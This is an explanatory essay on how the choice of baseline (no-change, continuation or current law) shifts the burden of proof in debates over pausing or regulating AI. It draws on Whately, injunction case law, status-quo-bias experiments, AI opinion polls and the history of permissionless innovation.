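# Which state of affairs counts as the status quo in AI development

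## What a status quo is and how it assigns the burden of proof

In the dispute over whether governments should restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI), each side says the other is proposing something radical and must justify it. People who want a halt argue that no superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, exists today, and that building one would change the world more than most laws ever have. AI companies and their defenders reply that AI has been advancing for decades and that governments hardly ever stop a whole field of technology. Each side treats a different state of affairs as the status quo, or existing state, and expects whoever would depart from it to justify doing so.

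A *baseline* is the state of affairs with which someone compares a proposal or an act. A *presumption* is a position that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Whoever bears the *burden of proof* must give that reason or lose the dispute. Usually the baseline is set first, the presumption then favors it, and the burden falls on whoever wants something else.

A presumption is a rule about who has to argue, and people can defend it with reasons. This distinguishes it from status quo bias and omission bias. Status quo bias is preferring an option because it is the existing one, without a good reason. Omission bias is judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm that results from not acting.

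### Three baselines

Most arguments about AI policy use one of three baselines, often without naming it.

| Baseline | What it assumes | What counts as the departure in AI | Who owes reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | The world as it stood at a chosen date, held fixed, including what AI could then do | Building more capable AI | Developers |
| Continuation | Present trends, AI progress among them, run on without new intervention | A pause, a cap or a ban | Those who want the restriction |
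| Current-law | The rules now in force stay in force | Any new AI law, and any repeal of an existing one | Whoever wants the rules changed |

For a garden fence, the three baselines are nearly the same. Whether we leave the fence alone, let events continue, or keep the law as it is, the fence will be in the same place next year. AI keeps changing, so the baselines differ, and the differences grow every year.

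Some invented numbers show how far. Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every year, and a legislature passes a law that slows this to a doubling every two years. After three years the measure stands at about 2.8 times its starting level, where without the law it would have stood at 8 times. Against the no-change baseline, the legislature has allowed AI to become almost three times as capable. Against the continuation baseline, it has taken away about 65% of the capability that would have existed. Both descriptions are correct, and a newspaper could run either as its headline. (People who judge harm face a similar choice, between comparing a person's situation with what it was before and comparing it with what it would otherwise have been.)

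A writer can forecast with one baseline and assign the burden of proof with another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development, does this openly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its Technical Governance Team, uses the continuation baseline as a prediction when it calls the present course the "default trajectory" and lists light regulation as the easy option because it is the default. But the team also holds that humanity should not build AI that could lead to extinction without first having "justified confidence" in a good outcome, which puts the burden on the builders. These positions are consistent because "default" can mean either what will happen if nobody intervenes or what ought to happen unless someone shows otherwise. Switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

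### Whately's rule

The usual source for the idea that the challenger must justify the change is Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828), a textbook of argument by an Anglican clergyman. Whately described a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the position already in place stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it. He added that a presumption is not an estimate of probability. A court that presumes a prisoner innocent does not make him prove his innocence, but it has not concluded that he is probably innocent either. If it took his innocence for granted, it would have to release him at once.

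Whately then extended the presumption to "every existing institution", though he supposed that most could be improved. He reasoned that "a change is not a good in itself", so anyone who demands one should show cause. The challenger should show both that the present arrangement is inconvenient and that a better one is possible.

That is a rather weak justification, and defenders of existing arrangements commonly add three reasons. People have tested the arrangement and know its faults. Switching takes money and effort. And people have made plans expecting things to stay as they were. These are good reasons when the existing state is stable, but in AI development each of them can support more than one candidate for the status quo.

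Past testing can support different baselines. People have lived with AI up to its present level and have learned rather little from that about far more advanced systems, which favours the no-change baseline. Developers can answer that releasing software without prior approval has also been tested, for decades, which favours current law. But that record comes from weaker systems than the ones in dispute, and a worldwide halt has hardly any record at all.

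The disruption caused by switching also falls on both sides. A company that has signed contracts for chips and data centres loses heavily if a government stops it, which is a reason to let development continue. But continued progress forces workers to retrain and schools to rethink their examinations, which is a reason to hold AI where it is. Expectations divide in the same way. An investor has planned around the trend and a lawyer around existing law, while a student halfway through a translation degree has planned on there being work for translators. A person can accept all three reasons for respecting the status quo and still not know which state of affairs those reasons favour.

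Whately saw that presumptions can conflict. When a reformer wants to lift an existing restriction, its defenders invoke the presumption against change. The reformer may reply that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", so the defenders must prove this one necessary. In AI the restriction is often still a proposal, and the baseline then determines how the two presumptions combine. On the continuation baseline, a ban is both a change and a restriction, so both presumptions count against its supporters. On the no-change baseline, the developer proposes the change and the critic proposes the restriction, so each has a burden of proof. Anyone who quotes Whately against a ban on superintelligence is therefore assuming that its development is the existing institution.

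He also allowed the presumption to differ between people and to reverse over time. An Anglican and a Presbyterian each had a presumption in favour of the church they already belonged to. The presumption was against Christianity when its first preachers arrived, and in its favour once it was established. The second example matters more for AI. By the same reasoning, a developer must give reasons before releasing a new system. A few years later, when hospitals and offices run on it, anyone who wants to withdraw it must give the reasons instead, even if nobody has proved anything in the meantime.

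### The last uncontested status

American courts routinely have to identify the status quo when they consider a preliminary injunction, an order that binds one party before the court has decided who is right. As a working rule, they define the status quo as the last uncontested status before the dispute.

The status quo is easiest to identify in property cases. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1960) heard a dispute over a fence. Francisco Villarreal had possession of two adjoining shares of land until May 1959, when the Garcia family drove the cattle off one of them and put up the fence. The court held that until the main trial settled who owned that share, the trial judge had to preserve the last peaceable and uncontested state of things, which was the one before the fence went up.

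The date used to identify the status quo can change how much a party has to prove. In *Whitfield v. Mullin* (2026), an unpublished decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, a disabled customs specialist wanted to keep working from home. Before 2020 he had gone in one day a week. His agency suspended in-person work from March 2020 to April 2022 because of the pandemic, then restored the single day, and in March 2025 ordered everyone back full time. The trial judge treated his request as a demand for something new and applied a heavier test, which required him to show that the law and facts clearly favoured him. The appeals court reversed. Whitfield had first objected on 2 March 2022, while everyone was still at home, so the last uncontested status was fully remote work. Because he was asking only to keep that arrangement, his burden was lighter. If he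 had waited until that summer to object, the baseline would presumably have been one day a week in the office.

The Ninth Circuit, quoting an earlier trademark case against Disney, also repeated why courts look to the situation before the disputed act. If the status quo included the infringement, nobody could get an injunction once the infringement had begun. Critics of AI companies can similarly argue that a company should not be able to release a product first and then claim protection for the situation that product created.

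The doctrine can work even in a dispute about AI, provided a single act started it. On 27 February 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using the AI company Anthropic's technology, and the Secretary of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judge in the federal district court for Northern California blocked those measures and wrote that her order "restores the status quo". She could identify that status quo because the dispute had a known start date. She restored a set of lawful options, and the department stayed free to move to other suppliers by ordinary means.

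AI development as a whole has no single day on which the controversy began. If it began with the founding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, the last uncontested status is a world without large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. If it began with the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a pause, the status quo is the AI of early 2023. Somebody has objected to nearly every technology at nearly every stage, so if any objection can set the date, the status quo will move back toward a world with no technology. Courts avoid this problem because they have a plaintiff, a defendant and a particular right in question, all of which politics lacks.

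Even if people agreed on a date for the status quo, they would still have to say what was uncontested at the time. It could have been the level of capability AI had reached, the pace at which it was improving, or the freedom of companies to train what they liked. Keeping capability at that level would mean halting further progress, whereas keeping that freedom would mean placing no restrictions on training.

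Some judges doubt the doctrine even in law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has called the status quo a "tricky metric" with no settled definition, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh went further in his concurrence in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), a Supreme Court case about a new Idaho statute. He listed four possible baselines: the situation before the law passed, after it passed, after a trial court ruled on an injunction, and after an appeals court did. Each was defensible, he wrote, but there was "no sound or principled reason" to make any one of them the rule for every new law. Always using the first would block plainly valid laws for years, while always using the second would keep plainly unlawful ones in force. He preferred to ask which side was likely to win in the end, at least when both stood to suffer serious harm in the meantime.

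The legal scholar Samuel Bray offers a way around the problem in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (2026). He argues that the main purpose of a preliminary injunction is to keep the court's later choices open, by stopping a party from "tearing down the disputed house" while the case runs. A judge should therefore weigh the harm from acting, the harm from waiting, and how much everyone will learn in the meantime. Applied to AI, this would mean asking which steps are irreversible instead of which state of affairs is normal. That seems like an improvement, but people also disagree about which steps are irreversible. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it cannot recall every copy. A halt to development looks reversible by comparison, but lifting it would not help someone who had died waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find.

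### A burden in debate and a burden in decision

A burden of proof in debate means that your claim needs evidence before anyone should believe it, while a burden of proof in decision means that you do not get your way if nobody proves anything.

A case in California illustrates a burden in decision. Elon Musk's company X.AI asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge refused in March 2026 because the company had not carried its "heavy burden" of showing that it was likely to win. The law therefore stayed in force while the suit went on, and the judge did not have to find it valid.

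Public arguments about AI risk often mix the burden of proof in debate with the choice of a baseline. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses warnings of extinction partly on the ground that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument as relying on an unstated premise, that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary. His argument places the burden of proof on those who give the warnings, but calling their claim extraordinary assumes a baseline for what is ordinary. If the baseline is the past, extinction by machine is a strange idea, but so is the idea that humans would stay in charge of machines that outthink them at everything, since neither has ever happened.

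*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, places the burden of proof on AI developers when regulators decide whether to allow a product. It argues that regulators should keep an AI product off the market until its developers fully understand its dangers, including a possible threat to human existence. The article borrows a reason from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 case over French nuclear tests, which is that the party threatening the damage may hold most of the information about it. If so, requiring the other side to prove the danger means requiring it to use information it doesn't have.

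One person could hold both of these positions, although they look like opposites. She could think that nobody has shown that AI is likely to kill everyone, and also that a developer should have to show that its system is safe before releasing it. Courts do something similar when they acquit a defendant they suspect is guilty.

Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that a lopsided burden of proof is justified less often than people think. If the aim is to find out what is true, they hold, everyone who makes a claim should support it, and treating one view as the default does damage. Their example is the stomach ulcer. Doctors assumed that excess acid caused ulcers, and when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported a bacterium in 1983, the profession demanded so much evidence for the new theory that the US National Institutes of Health did not accept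 antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. A lopsided burden does make sense if the aim is safety. A handyman who borrows a ladder may ask its owner for assurance that it will hold, and the owner has to provide it, because "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls."

On this account, neither Andreessen nor the people he criticises can be presumed right about the factual question. Whether a regulator should treat a new AI model like the ladder is a separate question, and the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

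Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, agree in part. They distinguish a duty to *possess* evidence for one's views from a duty to *produce* it in discussion. The duty to possess evidence is uneven only when the discussion serves some further purpose, such as deciding what to do. The duty to produce it can be uneven even among people who only want the truth, because this saves time. For example, someone who mentions that dinosaurs are extinct need not prove it, but someone who denies it should explain why. This shortcut depends on a view that nearly everyone in the conversation already shares, and the dispute over AI risk has no such shared view.

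### Does the phrase only restate people's priors?

Some people who argue about an AI pause would drop the phrase "burden of proof" altogether. They say that a person who uses it is only reporting a prior, the probability they gave to something before looking at the evidence, while pretending that the other side has all the work to do. They would rather people state their priors and defend them, because priors can be discussed, whereas "the burden is on you" tends to end the conversation. One person might start from the record of new technologies, most of which turned out well, another from a comparison with an approaching asteroid, and a third from what surveyed experts believe.

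As advice for a conversation this seems right, and for one person deciding alone it may be all there is to say. Let *p* be the probability that a new system causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit if it does not. Building the system is worthwhile, in expectation, when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, that is, when *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 1%. People can then decide whether to build by comparing their own estimate of *p* with the threshold, without needing a burden of proof. For example, they should build if they put *p* at 0.1%, but not if they put it at 10%.

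The difficulty starts when both of them live in the same country, because the government must either allow the system or forbid it and cannot act on both 0.1% and 10%. Under one rule, nobody may build until the developer shows that *p* is below 1%. Under another, anybody may build until a critic shows that *p* is above 1%. If the evidence is too weak to move either person, the system is forbidden under the first rule and allowed under the second, even though the priors and the evidence are the same. The burden in decision therefore determines whether the system may be built, which stating priors cannot do. The government can't avoid this by refusing to choose a rule, because the law already lets the developer go ahead where no statute requires approval.

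People's prior beliefs about the danger of AI still affect which rule they choose. Arguing that developers must prove safety *because* AI is dangerous assumes the point in dispute, and a critic of the pause can fairly object that making the same demand of every earlier invention would have stifled many good ones. A common answer is to split the burden. Those who worry must first show that some kind of AI could do grave harm. Once they have, each developer must show that its own system will not, much as American drug makers have had to show since 1938 that a new drug is safe before selling it. People then disagree about whether the first stage is complete, and about whether a pause would require developers to prove their own systems safe or to prove AI safe in general, which may be impossible. But a pause that exempts any system proven safe is hard to distinguish from a licensing scheme. Under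 either, a developer with an untested model has to wait if no one has ruled on it.

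## How the stated starting point changes answers: experiments and AI opinion polls

People often choose differently when a question presents one of the options as the existing one. Psychologists and economists have measured this effect since the 1980s, mostly with questions about investments, insurance policies and hypothetical diseases. It matters for AI polls because pollsters who ask about a pause or a ban have to describe a starting point, and they can choose from several.

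### Labelling an option as the existing one

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, some students read that they had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose between a moderate-risk share, a high-risk share and two safer securities. Others read that they had inherited a portfolio with much of the money already in one of these four investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing. There was a version for each existing investment, and each student saw only one version of the question.

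Across the questionnaire, people chose an option more often when it was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated that two equally popular options would split 59% to 41% if one of them became the status quo. With four equally popular options, the existing one would get 38.5% instead of 25%. The effect was weaker in people with a strong preference and stronger when there were more options. When the researchers explained the pattern afterwards, most students accepted that it existed but doubted that they would fall for it. Some of them may have had a good reason to keep the existing option, such as a guess that the great-uncle knew how to invest.

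The gap was far larger among people who had lived with their status quo. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied Californian electricity customers, some of whom had about three power cuts a year and others about fifteen. Customers ranked combinations of reliability and price. In each group, about 60% ranked their existing service first and only about 6% preferred the other group's, although the less reliable service came with a 30% lower bill. But these households weren't randomly assigned to their power lines. A family that loses power fifteen times a year may own a generator by now, or may never have minded much, so the status quo label probably explains only part of the gap.

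In the best-known experiment of this kind, the wording only implies the existing state. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain. Another group chose between the same programmes, but read that 400 people would die under the first, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% took the gamble. The word "saved" encourages readers to compare the outcomes with a world in which all 600 are dead, and "die" with one in which all 600 are alive. Most people avoided risk when the outcomes looked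 like gains and accepted it when they looked like losses. A law that slows AI can likewise be described as a gain relative to today or a loss relative to the current trend.

### Keeping things as they are and doing nothing

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students could keep the portfolio they inherited by doing nothing, so they may have been drawn to either the existing state or inaction. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated the two by inventing situations in which a change happens unless someone acts to stop it.

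The first experiment was about regret. In one story, Frank's investment manager asks whether he objects to moving his money into another company's shares. Frank does not object, and later learns that he would have been $1,200 better off keeping his old shares. Henry gets the same kind of question, objects, keeps his old shares, and later learns that he would have been $1,200 better off switching. Frank should feel worse if people regret change more, and Henry should feel worse if they regret acting more. Twenty people ranked the characters in five stories of this type. Fourteen usually thought the person who had acted to keep things the same would feel worse, and four usually thought the opposite.

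In a second experiment, fifty people chose between pairs of options that each had one advantage over the other. For example, one insurance policy (A) had a lower deductible, and another (B) paid a larger share of each bill. Suppose a woman has B and will keep it unless she asks for A. In another version, she has A, but her insurer will switch her to B unless she objects. Doing nothing gives her B in both versions, so if her choice differs, the policy she already has must be the reason. In a third version, she has B, but her insurer will switch her to A unless she objects. She starts with B, as in the first version, but doing nothing now gives her A. If her choice differs between the first and third versions, the result of doing nothing must be the reason.

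In Ritov and Baron's experiment, people contradicted themselves between versions in only about a quarter of the comparisons. When the contradiction depended on what inaction would lead to, 72% of the choices favored inaction. When it depended on which option already existed, 51% favored the existing option, which is close to chance. Status quo bias did appear (at 62%) in the versions where both options required action. So people may have some attachment to what they have, but in this experiment it disappeared when they could choose to do nothing.

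A third experiment removed action. People gave the number that would make two options equally attractive, and describing one option as the existing one did not change their answers. Ritov and Baron concluded that at least part of what others had called status quo bias is omission bias. People seem to treat the result of doing nothing as neutral, whatever it is, and to judge actions against it.

A government that does nothing about AI gets more capable AI every year, and it would have to pass a law to keep AI at today's level. Status quo bias would therefore incline a legislator toward a halt, while omission bias would incline them toward letting development continue. If Ritov and Baron's result carried over to AI, omission bias would usually prevail, and people would accept an enormous change because it required no action from them. It is far from certain that the result carries over, since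 their participants were choosing between insurance policies and nobody's survival was at stake.

The prediction also depends on who is deciding. "Development continues" describes inaction only for a government or a bystander. An executive at an AI company has to act to continue development, by hiring people, buying chips and starting the next training run, so omission bias would incline her to hold back.

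Blame may strengthen the preference for inaction. Baron and Ritov's follow-up, *Reference points and omission bias*, again varied the existing state and the act independently. People always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that did, while for the better outcome the difference shrank or reversed. If the same pattern applied to AI, people would judge a legislature that mistakenly halted it more harshly than one that mistakenly allowed it, even if both mistakes did equal harm.

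Ritov and Baron's remedy was to require a decision either way, so that neither option takes effect just because nobody acts. They were wary of sunset laws, which expire unless somebody renews them, because these may bias the outcome against the existing arrangement. In AI policy, their remedy would mean requiring a regulator to approve or refuse each new model, with no default outcome if it doesn't decide. Someone would still have to decide what the company may do while it waits.

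### How large the effects are

Later researchers have mostly found the same effects, though often smaller. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, reran the disease problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants. The wording changed people's choices by about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with about 1.1 in the original. Kühberger (1998), in *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, pooled 136 papers on many kinds of framing and found an average effect of roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

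Researchers also dispute what the disease problem measures. Mandel (2014) argued that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than if exactly 200 were saved, and found that the framing effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) removed the ambiguity in other ways and still found the effect.

Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Status Quo Bias*, repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions in two online experiments, each with just over 300 Americans. The bias appeared in three of the questions, including the one about the inheritance, but not in the one about the colour of a car. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and estimated an omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of uncertainty, from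 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was larger when people assigned blame than when they made decisions. This is a reason for caution in applying the estimate to AI, since a vote on a moratorium is a decision, although politicians presumably think about blame when they vote.

Effects of this size could swing a close vote, but they are very unlikely to turn a small minority into a large majority. When AI polls differ by forty points, these effects alone probably don't explain the gap.

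### What AI polls ask people to compare

Most pollsters who ask about AI ask about its pace. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives the full results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) includes a nearly identical question from February. Quinnipiac University pollsters asked people to compare AI's pace with what they had expected (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government has done too much or too little to regulate AI (*AI Topline*), and The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports the results.

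| Poll | What people judged | Implied baseline | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | Pace of AI | Continuation | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | Pace of AI | Continuation | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University | Pace of AI against their own expectation | Continuation, as a personal forecast | 51% faster, 38% as expected, 8% not as fast |
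| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Amount of government regulation | Current-law | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |

In the AP-NORC and Pew questions, "about right" means that the respondent is satisfied with the present trend. Someone who wants AI to advance a little more slowly and someone who wants it to stop tomorrow both have to answer "too fast", so the 64% does not measure support for a halt. Quinnipiac's question doesn't measure approval, because a person can be both surprised and delighted by how fast AI is advancing.

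The Annenberg and AP-NORC results are almost the same, although one question is about law and the other is about technology. Perhaps the same people want both slower AI and more rules. Or perhaps many respondents were expressing a general unease and would have picked the more worried answer to either question, in which case the stated baseline had little effect on their answers.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey that included the no-change baseline among its possible answers. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Of the 2,000 American adults interviewed in autumn 2025, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. The full report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*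 (2025), shows that 30% chose "never".

The institute also announced that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". This 5% wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette grouped them with people who would let companies develop it through normal business processes, for a total of 16%. Support for the status quo is therefore about three times as high if the term also covers development through normal business processes.

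Before answering, respondents read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. This is a continuation baseline, and most respondents accepted it as a forecast, with 67% expecting superhuman AI to be developed and 23% expecting something to prevent it. Yet most respondents also put the burden of proof on the builders or opposed building it at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team combines the forecast and the burden of proof in the same way, so the combination is not unique to specialists.

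Respondents could also support several policies at once. Since 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, at least 37% supported both. A pause followed by slow development would satisfy them, but other policies might too.

Changing the alternative moved the answers much further than any of the experiments suggested. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters from online panels about a ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe. Such a ban is close to a pure no-change baseline, except that it can end. It won by 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory safety standards. A ban on local data centres, worded identically both times, got 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules and 38% when the alternative was data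 centres with safeguards.

Respondents need not be biased to answer this way. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will consistently choose the ban over no regulation but reject it when standards are available. Campaigners can still exploit the difference. Supporters of a ban can truthfully cite 63% and opponents 21%, depending on what they say would happen without one. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That demand differs from the ban mainly in where it sets the threshold, and respondents could agree to it without giving up another option.

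A cleaner test of wording dates from April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems. YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 American adults about a pause in a question that cited more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks", and 69% were in favour. Critics thought the wording was loaded. YouGov then split a new sample into three groups, and support was 58% with no introduction, 61% with the leaders' warning, and 60% with the warning and a short opposing statement. The introductions made little difference, since support varied by only 3 points across the three groups. It differed by 8 points between the two polls when the wording was the same.

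That month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults and found that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Its question mentioned only that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggested that this more neutral wording might explain the lower support, though it also used a different panel and offered a neutral answer. More than two years later, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67% favoured pausing AI that outperforms humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place.

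All these questions present the pause as the proposed change. Even *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which included both "I support" and "I oppose" versions of a statement about regulation that slows AI, kept the slowdown as the intervention. Reversing the statement helps catch people who agree with everything, but in both versions development continues if nobody intervenes. If omission bias affected the answers, it should have lowered support for the pause, yet majorities still backed it. However, ticking "support" in a poll takes little effort, and respondents will not have to defend the consequences.

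### Bias and the missing experiment

Each side in the AI dispute can accuse the other of bias. Developers can say that people who want a halt are clinging to the world they know, and campaigners for a halt can say that legislators are letting a dangerous project continue because stopping it would require them to act. They could both be right about those people, but that wouldn't settle whether superhuman AI is a good idea. A view held because of bias may still be true, just as the student who keeps his great-uncle's shares out of inertia may own the best shares on the list.

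The polls can't establish that respondents are biased, because the percentages would look the same whether people said AI is moving too fast out of attachment to the present or after thinking hard about their jobs or human extinction. To check single arguments for bias, philosophers have proposed the reversal test, which involves asking whether someone who opposes a change in one direction would welcome a change in the other. Some philosophers also hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, which would make part of what psychologists call omission bias sound moral judgement.

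An experiment that changes only the baseline would help, but no one appears to have published one about superhuman AI. Ritov and Baron's design would suit it well. Every respondent would read the same descriptions of two futures, including their benefits, dangers and probabilities. In one future, AI stays at today's level for ten years, and in the other, companies build superhuman AI. Half the respondents would be told that the existing state is a world without superhuman AI, and the other half that it is a long-running course of development that leads to superhuman AI.

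Separately, the researchers would vary what happens if Congress does nothing. Half of the respondents would read that companies will go on to build superhuman AI unless Congress passes a ban. The other half would read that permission for large training runs expires on a fixed date, and that development stops unless Congress renews it. Everyone would then choose a future. If the label matters, support for a halt should be higher among people who read that today's world is the existing state. If the result of inaction matters, support should be higher among people who read that development stops unless Congress acts.

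Researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of either kind with about 3,100 respondents, a sample an ordinary polling firm could afford. They could also ask some respondents to decide as the head of an AI company, for whom doing nothing means not training the next model.

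## The American rule that software needs no permission, from 1997 to AI

No federal law requires companies to get a regulator's permission before releasing AI, so if Congress does nothing, they can go on releasing it. Officials and legislators chose this arrangement in the 1990s, when they were thinking about online shops and message boards, but Americans have published software under it for so long that it can seem like the natural state of things.

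### How the default came about

The internet began with the opposite rule. In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) quotes a 1982 MIT handbook on the ARPAnet, the government network from which the internet grew. The handbook told students that it was illegal to use the network for anything except direct support of government business, and that sending email for profit was "both anti-social and illegal". Officials opened the network to commerce only in the early 1990s, so defending the status quo in 1985 would have meant defending a ban on selling things online.

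In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. If someone on a message board libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but usually not the company that runs the board. According to Carson's Senate testimony, *Liability or Deniability?* (2026), Congress had the narrow aim of letting platforms moderate content without taking on a publisher's liability.

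On 1 July 1997 the Clinton White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, with five principles:

1. The private sector should lead, and governments should encourage industry to regulate itself.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where governments do have to step in, they should aim for a predictable, minimal, consistent and simple legal environment.
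4. Governments should recognise what is unique about the internet, and should not assume that rules written for telephones, radio and television fit it.
5. The same principles should apply across state and national borders.

The fourth principle also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a rule. Regulation should be only "a necessary means to achieve an important goal" on which there is broad consensus, so they have to show that the rule is needed and that people widely share its aim. Clinton ordered the heads of federal agencies to follow the principles, in a directive published in the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997). A later report from the Clinton administration called the principles "durable", though the administration was assessing its own policy.

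The White House gave practical reasons. Technology was changing so fast that rules would probably be out of date before they took effect. Starting an online business cost little, so competition could protect customers. The White House also wanted to act before other governments did. It asked for a ban on internet tariffs "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs", which suggests that the drafters knew how quickly people start defending a rule once it exists.

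They did not treat the default as absolute. They preferred to monitor electronic payments case by case, but expected that government might later have to ensure the safety of payment systems. Software also sometimes needed permission in that decade, when officials thought it dangerous enough. The federal government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some.

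A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so the drug stays off the market if the agency does nothing. Congress could have required similar approval for online services, but it chose not to make their providers wait.

### Thierer's argument

Thierer turned this policy into a general rule, *permissionless innovation*, under which people may release new technology without prior approval and society deals with any harm afterward. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he describes as holding back an invention until its developers prove it harmless. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict experiments in advance.

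He begins with benefits that nobody can foresee. The officials who kept commerce off the ARPAnet probably meant well, he argues, but they could not imagine search engines or online shops, so they could not consider that the ban would block them. Regulators will hear from the victims if they approve a harmful product but from hardly anyone if they block a useful one, because the people it would have helped don't know what they missed.

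Inventors often learn by trial and error, finding out what a product is good for and what is wrong with it only after people start using it. People also adapt by changing their habits or finding fixes. A ban stops this learning, and so can prevent people from discovering that the ban was unnecessary.

The experiments are tolerable because the law offers remedies when they cause harm. *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee, lists some that already apply to AI: product defect law, recalls, civil rights law, and rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. These remedies apply after harm has happened, so legislators don't have to guess which inventions will cause it.

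Together, these steps make wrongly forbidding an invention seem worse than wrongly allowing it. This is a better argument than an appeal to tradition, but each step depends on facts about the technology. If the technology's harms were large and irreversible, wrongly allowing it could be the worse mistake.

Thierer allows precaution where harm is highly probable and "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", and gives uranium and bazookas as examples. In an interview with Jared Meyer, he also mentioned new drugs. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017) concedes that the precautionary principle is often less rigid than its critics suggest. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about cases where the evidence is unclear.

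Requiring high probability is odd when the harm is catastrophic. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, as in the earlier example, any chance of disaster above 1% is too high, yet few people would call even 5% "highly probable". Thierer also wants regulators to do a cost-benefit analysis in each case, which here would favour the precaution that his conditions rule out.

### From the internet to AI

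By March 2024, Thierer had recommended the 1997 Framework to Congress as a model for AI. In his May 2025 testimony, he asked whether AI would be "born free" or born in a "regulatory cage", and proposed that Congress bar states for some years from regulating it heavily. His evidence was the growth of the digital economy, which in 2022 had more than $4 trillion in gross output and 8.9 million jobs.

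Those figures show that the industry grew under the rule, but not how much of that growth the rule caused. Thierer compares the United States with Europe, which he says ruined its technology sector by regulating too much. Europe also differs in its languages and its supply of venture capital, among other things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the law. But it does give people who want European-style rules in the United States a reason to explain why the results would be better this time.

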